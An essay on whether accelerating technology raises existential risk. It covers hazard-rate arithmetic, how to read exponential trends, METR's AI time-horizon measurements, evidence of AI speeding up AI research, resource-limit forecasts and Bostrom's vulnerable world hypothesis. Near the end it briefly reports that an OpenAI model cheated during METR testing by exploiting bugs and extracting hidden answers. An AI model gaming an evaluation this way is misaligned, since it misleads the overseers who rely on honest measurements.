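# Accelerating Technology, Existential Risk and the Case for Foresight

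## The claim, its terms and its history

Since the middle of the twentieth century, scientists, philosophers and economists have argued that technology is becoming able to destroy humanity, that its power is growing at an accelerating rate, and that people should therefore look further ahead or slow down. Nuclear weapons prompted the argument, and later writers extended it to engineered pathogens, nanotechnology, climate change and, most prominently today, artificial intelligence. The argument applies to technical power of any kind that outgrows people's ability to handle it.

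### Terms

Existential risk is the probability of an existential catastrophe, which is human extinction or an equally complete and permanent loss of what humanity could have become. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow might be such a loss. The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized the idea in 2002, and definitions still differ slightly. *Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), counts any event that kills everyone or permanently reduces global welfare to about zero. By both definitions, the world wars fell far short of an existential catastrophe, and a nuclear war that killed most people alive would not qualify if the survivors eventually rebuilt.

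A probability of this kind means little without a period of time attached. The hazard rate is the chance of catastrophe per unit of time, given survival so far. If a house has a one-in-a-thousand chance of burning down each year, the chance that it still stands after a century is 0.999 to the power of 100, or about 90%. At the same yearly risk, the chance falls to 37% after a thousand years and to about 1 in 22,000 after ten thousand.

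Trammell and Aschenbrenner write the same thing for a hazard rate δ that may change over time. The chance of surviving to date t is

S(t) = exp(−∫₀ᵗ δ(s) ds)

Extending that integral over all future time gives the cumulative risk, X. Because X is a sum of hazard, not a probability, it can exceed 1. The chance of never suffering the catastrophe is e^(−X), which shrinks as X grows and is zero if X is infinite. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes X infinite. Humanity therefore has a chance of lasting indefinitely only if the hazard rate falls fast enough to keep X finite.

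That is why so much depends on a time of perils, a limited period of high existential risk followed, if humanity survives it, by lasting low risk. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1% a year for three centuries and then halves every century, cumulative risk comes to 0.4, and the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 67%. If the rate never fell, the same precautions during those three centuries would only delay the catastrophe. Anyone who invokes a time of perils therefore has to argue both that risk is high now and that it will later be low, and the second claim is harder to support. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think there are good reasons to believe in such a period, but they note that its proponents have done little to defend it.

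"Acceleration" causes the most confusion of these terms because people use it in two senses. Here it means reaching the same technologies sooner than on a comparison path. A government that doubles its research budget for ten years accelerates technology in this sense, even if growth then returns to its old pace. The other sense is a growth rate that keeps increasing, called a "rising growth rate" here. Evidence for one is not necessarily evidence for the other.

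### How the worry arose

The mathematician John von Neumann (1955) set out most of the argument in *Can we survive technology?*, written for *Fortune* magazine while he was serving on the US Atomic Energy Commission. His account of why speed was dangerous is still unusual. Human reaction times and habits fix the pace of most activities, he reasoned, so people had used faster machines to do larger things in the same time, across larger markets, states and battlefields, rather than the same things in less time. This was tolerable while there was more of the earth to expand into, but by the 1940s the room was running out, and expansion could no longer absorb further acceleration.

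Von Neumann added two points that later writers kept. He feared that even a minor invention in nuclear weaponry could decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He also held that the danger was "intrinsic" to technical power, since the techniques that threaten people are the useful ones or closely related to them.

Von Neumann's conclusion gives little support to those who cite him in favour of slowing down. He ruled out banning dangerous technologies at the start, partly because useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate for long, and partly because only a world authority could enforce a ban, and a world able to create one would already have solved its political problem. "For progress there is no cure," he wrote, and he put what hope he had in a long run of small, correct decisions. He urged readers to think past the problems of the day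 to those of later decades. But he also warned in his closing lines, which the Institute for Advanced Study's *Of Historical Note* reprints, that most first guesses about how technology will change society turn out wrong. His own guesses bear this out, since he thought energy might be free within a few decades and expected deliberate control of the climate in about the same time.

The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. *Why the future doesn't need us*, by the computer scientist Bill Joy (2000), quotes at length a passage from *Pale Blue Dot* (1994) in which Sagan imagines the same events on many planets. A species discovers science and, almost at once, acquires the means to alter its world. Some species "place limits on what may and what must not be done" and survive, and others perish. Sagan added to von Neumann's account the idea that a species could get past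 the danger. The passage describes this idea more than it argues for it, and gives no estimate of how long the dangerous period lasts and no reason why the risk should stay low afterwards.

Derek Parfit, a moral philosopher at Oxford, had supplied the argument's ethical stakes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. According to EA Forum's *Derek Parfit*, most people see the bigger difference between peace and the 99% war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because only the war that kills everybody ends human history. In 2011 he wrote that "we live during the hinge of history", citing the unprecedented speed of change. He also gave a reason to think the danger would pass, quoted in EA Forum's *Hinge of history*, which was that our descendants could spread "through this galaxy". Joy had already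 raised the doubt that people who leave the earth may take their problems with them.

Parfit's hinge is a time when a great deal depends on what people do, while Sagan's time of perils is one when catastrophe is likely. The two are easy to confuse. William MacAskill (2020), in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, argues that the hinge claim is false, but a reader who agrees with him could still consistently think the present century very dangerous.

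Joy, then chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, changed the view of who could cause mass destruction. He thought that genetics, nanotechnology and robotics would put it within reach of small groups or single people, who would need only knowledge. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, at least for a time, and biological and chemical programmes had tended to require large-scale activity. He also stressed that an engineered organism or a tiny self-copying machine can multiply, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Private companies were developing these technologies for profit, which would make the work harder to police than work in a government laboratory. Joy thought the breakthrough to "assemblers", machines that build things atom by atom, would quite likely come within twenty years, but nobody has built the general-purpose kind he had in mind. His point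 about small groups does not depend on assemblers and remains relevant.

Joy also cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate that the risk of extinction is at least 30%, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's that we have a "better than even chance" of survival. He gave no period for either, so neither can be converted into a hazard rate. In *Our Final Century* (2003), Martin Rees, Britain's Astronomer Royal, put the odds that present civilisation would survive to 2100 at no better than even, and he listed laboratory error among the threats, along with war and terrorism. Even odds over a century imply a hazard of about 0.7% a year. But Rees was talking about the collapse of civilisation, from which people might recover, so his figure is not an estimate of existential risk.

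Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, did estimate existential risk. In *The Precipice* (2020) he put it at about one in six over the next hundred years, or roughly 0.18% a year, and the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and supervolcanoes at about one in ten thousand over the same period. If he is even roughly right, nearly all the danger comes from human activity. The book also combined Parfit's account of the stakes and Sagan's form of the argument with a survey of particular threats. Ord's figures are careful judgements. There is no record of past human extinctions from which to calculate a frequency, so the one-in-six estimate deserves about as much weight as the reasoning behind it.

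### The argument in five premises

None of these writers set the whole thing out as a numbered argument, and they would not all have accepted every line of it. Put together, it runs:

1. Technical power is growing fast, or ever faster.
2. Greater technical power brings with it the means to destroy everyone.
3. Speed raises cumulative risk, and does not merely bring the same risk forward.
4. Safeguards fall behind the dangers they are supposed to contain.
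5. The possible loss outweighs what delay would cost.

Popular versions of the argument tend to go straight from the first two premises to the conclusion, skipping premise 3. But if every dangerous technology will arrive sooner or later, faster arrival may leave the total risk unchanged, or even lower it by shortening the time people spend exposed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner attribute to Parfit, Sagan and Ord the view that humanity is in a time of perils and that acceleration could make it worse. They agree about the time of perils but argue that, given good enough regulation, faster progress would probably lower cumulative risk or leave it unchanged. How widely that result applies depends on whether the danger comes from remaining in a condition, such as possessing nuclear arsenals (state risk), or from introducing something new (transition risk).

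Premise 2 is also a stronger claim than it appears. The power to kill everyone, or to ruin the future permanently, may be uncommon even though the power to do great damage is common. Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", that at some level of technology devastation becomes the default outcome, is one attempt to link the two.

### Two conclusions

People usually take the argument as a case for foresight or restraint, and often for both. Foresight is organised effort to find out in advance what a technology may do and to prepare for it. Restraint means delaying, limiting or forgoing a technology. Joy wanted both, calling for "more thinking up front" and for "relinquishment", by which he meant giving up certain lines of research altogether. His examples show how different the two are. The Pugwash conferences, at which scientists discuss arms control, began in 1957, which Joy judged roughly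 fifteen years too late. Holding them earlier would have been foresight, and it would not have required anyone to stop doing physics. The United States' decision to abandon biological weapons, which Joy admired, was restraint.

The case for foresight needs only a fairly weak version of the argument. New capabilities must keep arriving (a modest form of premise 1), some of them must be dangerous enough to matter (premise 2), and adequate safeguards must not appear in time on their own (a modest form of premise 4). Premise 5 is easy to meet because looking ahead takes few resources compared with the losses at stake. Premise 3 is unnecessary, because someone who thinks that speed only brings a danger forward still has reason to prepare for it, and has less time to do so. The case also requires a premise missing from the list, that people can predict well enough for the effort to be useful, which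 von Neumann doubted. The philosophers Gaston Berger and Hans Jonas reached a similar conclusion about the need for foresight, but they reasoned from the responsibilities that come with power.

The case for a general slowdown to reduce existential risk depends on all five. It fails if speed adds nothing to cumulative risk, if safeguards keep up, or if the delay does more harm than good. It also depends on a condition not on the list, that people can slow the dangerous work without slowing the protective work just as much. Von Neumann accepted much of the argument but rejected restraint because he doubted this last condition. Ord disagrees at an earlier step, since he attributes the problem more to a lack of wisdom than to an excess of technology.

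A separate case for slowing down does not depend on premise 3. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that people who care mainly about the near term may want to postpone a danger even if doing so doesn't change the long-run odds, because they and their children would get more safe years. This motive is respectable, but the enormous stakes in the argument about humanity's whole future don't apply to it.

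The premises are best tested in the order listed, because each introduces the subject of the next. The first topic is the growth of technical power and what a rising curve can establish. Next is whether that power endangers everyone, and then whether speed adds to the danger or only changes its timing. The record of safeguards follows, since a safeguard that arrives in time can undo the effect of speed. The value of the future and what delay would lose come after that, because they determine how much a given reduction in risk is worth. Once it is clear which of the five premises hold up, the remaining questions are whether people have a duty to look ahead, whether they are any good at it, and whether they should also slow down.

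## How to read an exponential trend, and what it cannot show

Premise 1, that technical power is growing fast or ever faster, covers two patterns of growth that lead to very different futures. Telling them apart takes a little mathematics, and even someone who reads the curve correctly needs to know much more to decide how to respond.

### Three curves that start alike

A quantity grows exponentially when it grows by the same percentage in every period. If y is the quantity and r is its growth rate,

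dy/dt = r·y, which gives y(t) = y₀·e^(rt)

The doubling time T equals ln 2 / r and never changes. If T is in days, the quantity grows each year by a factor of

2^(365/T)

A quantity that doubles every year grows by a factor of 2 a year, and one that doubles every six months grows by a factor of 4. People often describe exponential growth as speeding up because the amount added each year keeps getting larger, but the growth rate stays the same.

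In faster-than-exponential growth, the rate itself rises. A simple version is

dy/dt = r·y^(1+a), with a greater than zero

The growth rate here is r·y^a, so it rises with y, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. As a result, y reaches infinity on a definite date. No physical quantity can do that, so the curve must fail before then. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to some two thousand years of population estimates in *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*, published in *Science*. The curve fitted the estimates very well, but world population growth peaked at a little over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since dropped below 1%. On the date in the title, the population was roughly 8.3 billion.

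S-shaped growth slows as it nears a limit. The usual version is the logistic curve, which has a ceiling K:

dy/dt = r·y·(1 − y/K)

While y is tiny compared with K, the term in brackets is almost 1 and the growth is almost exponential. Suppose a quantity starts at a thousandth of its ceiling. After a true exponential has doubled five times, the logistic curve is only 3% below it, and after seven doublings it is 11% below. After ten, the logistic curve is at half the exponential's height and halfway to its ceiling. Anyone whose measurements could be wrong by a factor of two might easily miss the slowdown until then.

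An exponential curve has no "knee", or point where it turns sharply upwards, although people often speak of one and some place it in the present. If something doubles every year, a twenty-year plot of it appears to take off around year 16. A forty-year plot appears to take off around year 36, with year 16 deep in the flat part. The apparent bend comes from the scale of the vertical axis. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by the same factor, the line is straight. A particular level can still matter a great deal, such as the level at which a machine can design a pathogen, but understanding why it matters requires knowledge about pathogens, which the shape of the curve cannot provide.

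### How long a task AI can do

The most discussed current trend of this kind is in artificial intelligence. Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on software and research tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. For each model, they estimated a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model would succeed half the time. The horizon measures difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and the researchers thought the pace might have increased since 2024.

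In January METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228 and fitted the line again from three different starting years.

| Line fitted to models since | Doubling time | Growth per year | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | about 196 days | 3.6 times | 3.6 years |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times | 2.4 years |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times | 1.6 years |

The three lines share most of their recent data. METR reused its older estimates for models before 2023. Extending the lines three years gives increases of about 47, 330 and 5,000 times, so the choice of starting year alone changes the forecast a hundredfold.

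The shrinking doubling times are some evidence that the growth rate is rising, but they do not prove it. METR's older task set also shows them shrinking, from 196 to 165 to 109 days. But changing the tasks was enough to cut the post-2023 figure from 165 days to 131. The change lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised the one for GPT-5 by 55%, which makes the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty. A single increase in pace around 2024 would also produce this table, and would be much less alarming than a growth rate that keeps rising.

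*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why METR fits an exponential. On data up to March 2025, it fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which grows faster than an exponential. METR also rejects the logistic curve, because it has seen no sign of slowing and because small differences in the data can produce wildly different ceilings when a logistic is fitted to its early part alone. That is fair, but the lack of slowing only rules out a nearby ceiling, since one ten doublings away would not yet show in the data.

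A more immediate problem is that METR's tasks at the time could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, as METR warned in May 2026 when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to the chart. The January set contained only 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the rest. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated the series on 20 November. The update added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working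 week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or grows about tenfold a year. So growth had not slowed by late 2026. It also looks no faster than the January line from 2024, though the change of tasks makes that comparison rough.

The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. However, a systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down, and counting people's failed attempts would raise them by 28–47%. An earlier note by METR (2026) suggested a correction in the other direction. It estimated that noise in the task lengths might have inflated the best models'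 50% horizons enough to require a cut of about 30%, with a possible range of 0 to 60%. Multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the trend line on a logarithmic chart up or down but doesn't change its slope, so the doubling time stays the same. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test for one likely source of such an error, which is that METR may have hired stronger people for its harder tasks.

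The series also covers a narrow kind of work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have success criteria that a computer can check. Its human timings come from people new to the project, who take longer than an experienced colleague would. In other fields, horizons grow at a similar rate but differ greatly in length. METR (2026) puts horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

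### Growth that does not speed up

AI is an unusual case, because growth in the wider economy has not sped up over the last century and a half. Income per person in the United States has grown at about 2% a year since around 1870, doubling roughly every 35 years. Electricity, antibiotics, computers and the internet all arrived in that time, and none of them produced a lasting rise in the rate. In most rich countries, growth has been slower since the 1970s than in the decades before. The economist Thomas Philippon goes further in *Additive Growth* (2022), arguing that productivity in rich countries has grown by about the same amount each year, which would make even "exponential" too strong a description. Growth rates have certainly risen over several thousand years, since economies before 1700 hardly grew at all per person.

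Growth has held up as well as it has because countries have put more and more people into research. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?", by Nicholas Bloom and his co-authors, measures research effort roughly as the number of researchers a given amount of spending could hire, and research productivity as the growth each researcher generates. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years for decades, an exponential trend known as Moore's law. But by 2014, sustaining that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so research productivity in chips had fallen by nearly 7% a year. The paper found that research productivity had also fallen in medicine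 and in work to raise crop yields. For the US economy as a whole, it estimates that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. To keep growing at the same rate, the country would have to double its research effort every 13 years.

The size of the fall in research productivity depends on counting each idea as a percentage improvement. If an idea instead adds a fixed amount, as Philippon's straight line suggests, researchers today may be about as productive as those two generations ago. Either way, results can follow a smooth exponential while the cost of getting them rises steeply, and the curve shows neither that rise nor when funders will stop paying more.

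### Kurzweil's law

Ray Kurzweil has made the most ambitious case for a rising growth rate. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) he argued that evolution, including technological evolution, uses the results of each stage to build the next, so the pace keeps increasing. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve. But when one approach nears its limits, he said, pressure builds for another to replace it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and the successive S-curves add up to continued exponential growth. He also claimed that the exponential rate itself grows exponentially. By his figures, the computing speed a dollar could buy doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001. He concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. His book *The Singularity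 Is Near* (2005) predicted a complete transformation of human life in 2045.

Part of Kurzweil's evidence was a chart on which milestones, from the origin of life to the personal computer, come increasingly close together. The physicist Theodore Modis, whose own list of milestones Kurzweil had drawn on, objected that the growth of complexity fits a logistic curve at least as well, in which case the rate of change would now be near its peak. Whoever picks the milestones will also know of more recent milestones than early ones, and will divide recent history more finely. The writer Kevin Kelly argued in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that an exponential curve has no knee, so people at any point along it would see themselves as standing just before the take-off.

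Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves disputed the mechanism in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011). They expected a "complexity brake", in which each further step in understanding a system such as the brain requires more specialised knowledge and takes longer. This is close to what Bloom and his co-authors later measured. But Allen and Greaves also thought that human-level AI would require a deep scientific theory of human cognition, and AI models have since advanced considerably without one.

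Kurzweil's own measure, computing speed per dollar, has provided stronger evidence against him than his critics did. In *Trends in GPU Price-Performance*, Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu (2022) looked at 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021 and found that it doubled about every two and a half years. Computing got enormously cheaper, as Kurzweil predicted, but the doubling time grew longer instead of shorter, which contradicts a general law of rising growth rates. A narrower claim might still hold, that the rate rises in a field whose products do the field's own research.

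### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

AI may be such a field, and the identity in Bloom's paper can be used to model its progress. Let A be the capability of the best AI. Suppose that research effort grows in proportion to A^λ, because better AI does more of the work, while research productivity shrinks in proportion to A^(−β), because the remaining problems are harder. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises without outside help, which is what people call an intelligence explosion. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If β is larger, progress driven by AI alone slows down, however much of the research AI does. Learning that AI writes most of a company's code therefore doesn't settle which case holds, because it is evidence about λ but not about β.

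The most direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which four researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the company's internal index of AI capability had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not the cause. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that METR thought a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but could not explain why it lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up, and it put the overall increase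 in pace at between 1.3 and 3 times.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders cannot check the most important step. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports a sceptic's complaint that the document "is missing too much". It also quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most worried, asking for far more and better concrete evidence. According to the published figures, staff using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, yet the company's progress roughly doubled. Either something other than staff output limits progress, or the staff overrate the help they get. In a 2025 trial by METR, with much weaker tools, experienced programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower.

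The apparent trend also depends on which models are plotted. Zvi, who regards the situation as grim, concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that with only public models on the chart, a critic could argue for one jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. That argument fails once the unreleased internal models are included. Companies do not use all their models equally or publish all their scores, so outsiders saw a different trend from insiders.

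Ramez Naam, a technology writer, thinks that the benchmarks are misleading. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he compares them with figures that OpenAI and Google released on real tasks inside the companies. He calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear tasks and faulty tools. Estimates extrapolated from METR's series were 41 and 33 times higher, respectively. METR had expected a gap because experts work faster than its hired testers, but only up to about tenfold. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap equals about 18 months of progress, so its size alone offers little reassurance. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's real-task horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. He also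 cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up, but leave open how much came from AI. Their finding could hold even if METR is right about training compute, which is only one of the inputs.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more optimistic, though it draws on the same kind of data. It estimates that the success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. A model can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still be unreliable on tasks longer than 15 minutes, so whether its horizon is minutes or hours depends on how much failure the user will accept.

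AI is probably speeding up AI research, but nobody outside the companies can say exactly how much. The published evidence does not prove that λ exceeds β. A doubling of the pace over one year could be a one-off gain, after which growth continues exponentially at the new rate. An intelligence explosion requires the doubling time to keep shrinking, and it will take several more measurements to tell whether it does. METR reported that AI's contribution was growing and that it saw no significant bottleneck ahead, which is a reason to measure often.

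### What a trend leaves out

Even if all the doubts above are misplaced and the steepest line in the table is exactly right, it does not follow that anyone should slow down.

An exponential trend line describes the past. Trends end for many reasons, often because people stop wanting more. The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and the largest bomb ever tested, in 1961, had a yield of about 50,000, so the record had doubled every 17 months on average. Someone extending that line in 1961 would have expected a bomb thousands of times larger by 1980. Nobody built one because a bigger bomb had no military use, which an engineer could not have learned from the yield figures. The largest weapons in service have since become smaller.

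Harm does not have to grow with the quantity on the chart. The world's solar power capacity has doubled about every three years for decades, and its chart looks as dramatic as the ones that frighten people. The quantity may also help defenders as much as attackers. An AI model that can work for a week to find flaws in software can do so for an owner who wants to repair them. If both sides improve tenfold a year, the balance between them may not change, although how quickly defenders use this help is a separate question. If speed only makes a danger arrive sooner, delay gives people more time without making them safer, and it also postpones the benefits.

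A growth curve also cannot show what people ought to do about it. David Hume remarked in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) that writers on morals slide from "is" to "ought" without explaining how, and a growth curve describes only what is. Two people may agree about every point on METR's chart and every risk attached to it, yet one may want to slow AI development for the sake of future generations while the other wants to speed it up for the sake of a dying parent. More measurements will not settle their disagreement, because it is about what matters.

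This objection applies to foresight as well as restraint, because a rising trend alone doesn't justify even forming a committee. The case for foresight needs further premises. These are modest and, for many technologies, easy to supply, but they have to come from outside the trend.

If biologists or security experts can say at what level a capability becomes dangerous, the growth rate can be used to estimate roughly when it will reach that level. Given the spread in the table, a dangerous level a hundred times the present one is between about one and a half and three and a half years away. That range is narrow enough for deciding whether to begin preparing, because the decision would be the same at either end. Deciding whether to halt an industry next month would require knowing much more.

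### Two extrapolations that argued for restraint

*The Limits to Growth* (1972), by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, is the best-known argument for restraint based on growth curves. It used a computer model, built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology for a group called the Club of Rome, that linked population, food, industry, pollution and natural resources. In the standard run, growth continued until resources ran short, and population and industry collapsed during the twenty-first century. Doubling the resources led to a collapse from pollution instead. The book called for a deliberate halt to the growth of population and industrial capital.

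Their most quoted table shows how exponential growth eats up a fixed stock. If known reserves would last s years at present consumption, and consumption grows at a rate r, they last only

ln(r·s + 1) / r years

For copper, s was 36 and r was 4.6% a year, which gives 21 years. Five times the reserves would last 48 years. The arithmetic is correct, but copper consumption then grew only about half as fast, and known reserves are larger today than in 1970 despite all the mining since. This is because "reserves" means ore that people have found and can mine at a profit. When copper becomes scarce, its price rises, companies look for more, and buyers switch to aluminium or fibre-optic cable. A group at the University of Sussex showed in *Models of Doom* (1973) that modest, steady improvements in finding resources and controlling pollution would indefinitely postpone the collapse the model predicted.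 The original model let population and industry grow exponentially but limited technology much more tightly.

*The Limits to Growth* did not predict that copper would run out in 1993. The table was an illustration, and the collapse in the book's standard run was still decades away. Gaya Herrington (2021) compared the model with later data in the *Journal of Industrial Ecology* and found that the world had most closely tracked two of its scenarios, one ending in collapse and the other in a much gentler decline. As with the logistic curve, the two paths had not yet diverged enough for the data to show which one the world was following, and here billions of lives depend on which it is.

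The Ehrlich-Simon wager was a cleaner test of a similar dispute. The biologist Paul Ehrlich had warned in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that population growth would cause mass starvation. The economist Julian Simon argued that human ingenuity makes resources more plentiful over time, and he offered to bet on the price of any raw material his opponents chose. In 1980 Ehrlich and two colleagues picked chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and notionally bought $200 worth of each. Simon would pay the difference if the same quantities cost more in September 1990, after inflation, and Ehrlich would pay it if they cost less. World population grew by about 800 million over the decade, yet all five metals became cheaper in real terms, and Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

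Simon won the bet, but he was also rather lucky. Prices were high in 1980, and tin fell steeply after a producers' cartel collapsed in 1985. *Luck or Skill?* (Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski, 2010) found that Ehrlich would have won in about three in five of the other ten-year periods since 1900. He would have comfortably won a bet made around 2000, just before Chinese demand pushed up metal prices. None of these results reveals much about whether population growth leads to disaster, because a decade is short and metal prices respond to wars, recessions and cartels.

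These two cases show that particular premises were missing. They don't discredit all warnings based on growth, though opponents of restraint like to cite them as if they did. The resource forecasters never gave a good reason why substitution and discovery would fail to keep up. A warning that supplies the missing premise can be sound. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland noted that production of chlorofluorocarbons, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, was growing quickly. They also worked out how chlorine from these gases would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere, and why nothing lower down would remove the gases first. The trend in production mattered because they could say what each additional tonne would do. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica.

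### Signs of a misused trend

A starting date chosen for effect is the easiest fault to spot. Fitting the line again from several other dates shows whether the conclusion holds. METR published fits from three starting years, and anyone who quotes only the 89-day figure leaves out the two slower ones. Sceptics can make the same mistake. Naam's claim that progress on real tasks has fallen far behind the forecasts relies heavily on the months from June to October 2026. Four months of data can cast doubt on a trend of several years, but that is too short a period to overturn it.

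It is harder to notice that an index has no known link to harm. A useful test is to ask what would change in the world if the index doubled. That question has an answer for bomb yield or the number of working missiles. For a general score of AI ability, there may be no answer until someone connects the score to a task that matters, such as breaking into a power grid, and the connection may be weak. Newsroom America reports that METR, in its November update, also asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the results useful, although the same update found task lengths still growing exponentially. The index was growing without matching growth in what people fear, AI that can direct its own research. Ehrlich and Simon had a similar argument in 1995, when Ehrlich and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second bet, on 15 trends that included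 global temperature and the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused because he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy. Ehrlich would have won on temperature and carbon dioxide, and Simon on life expectancy.

A test is saturated once models solve nearly every task in it. Scores can then hardly rise, so progress seems to stop even if models keep improving. A test can also suggest progress that hasn't happened, because near the top of its range a few odd results can change the estimate a lot. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on whether it counted runs that involved cheating as successes or failures. The model had exploited bugs and extracted hidden answers more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up.

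## How to trace technical power to a danger for everyone

Growing technical power endangers everyone only if someone can use it to do harm on an enormous scale, someone does so on purpose or by mistake, and no one stops the harm in time. A growth curve alone cannot establish all three conditions.

Killing everyone is also much harder than killing a great many people. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, points out that a catastrophe would have to reach virtually everyone in every environment people live in, leave any survivors unable to support themselves or have children, and defeat every attempt to respond. A pathogen that spreads before it makes people ill might do that, and so might smoke that blocks sunlight for years or an intelligent adversary that looks for survivors, but a bigger explosion does not. Martin Rees, who has warned of catastrophe for decades,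 says in Undark's *On Humanity’s Tenuous Future* that human extinction is most unlikely, though he thinks people will be lucky to avoid major setbacks to civilisation this century.

### The urn of inventions

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People have drawn many balls, mostly white and none black. Bostrom attributes the absence of a black ball to luck rather than care, and adds that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

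Bostrom's main illustration is a different history of the atomic bomb. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, when nobody knew how hard a bomb would be to make. Later work showed that it requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass had been enough. Szilard could not have kept that secret for long, because he would have had to explain the danger to persuade colleagues to stop publishing, and any inventive physics student could soon have worked it out. No government could have confiscated all the glass, metal and batteries.

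The vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless the world has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for a small group to do something that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
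- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states think their vital security is at stake.
- People's motives vary as widely as they do now. Many pursue money, power or convenience, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at a high cost to themselves.

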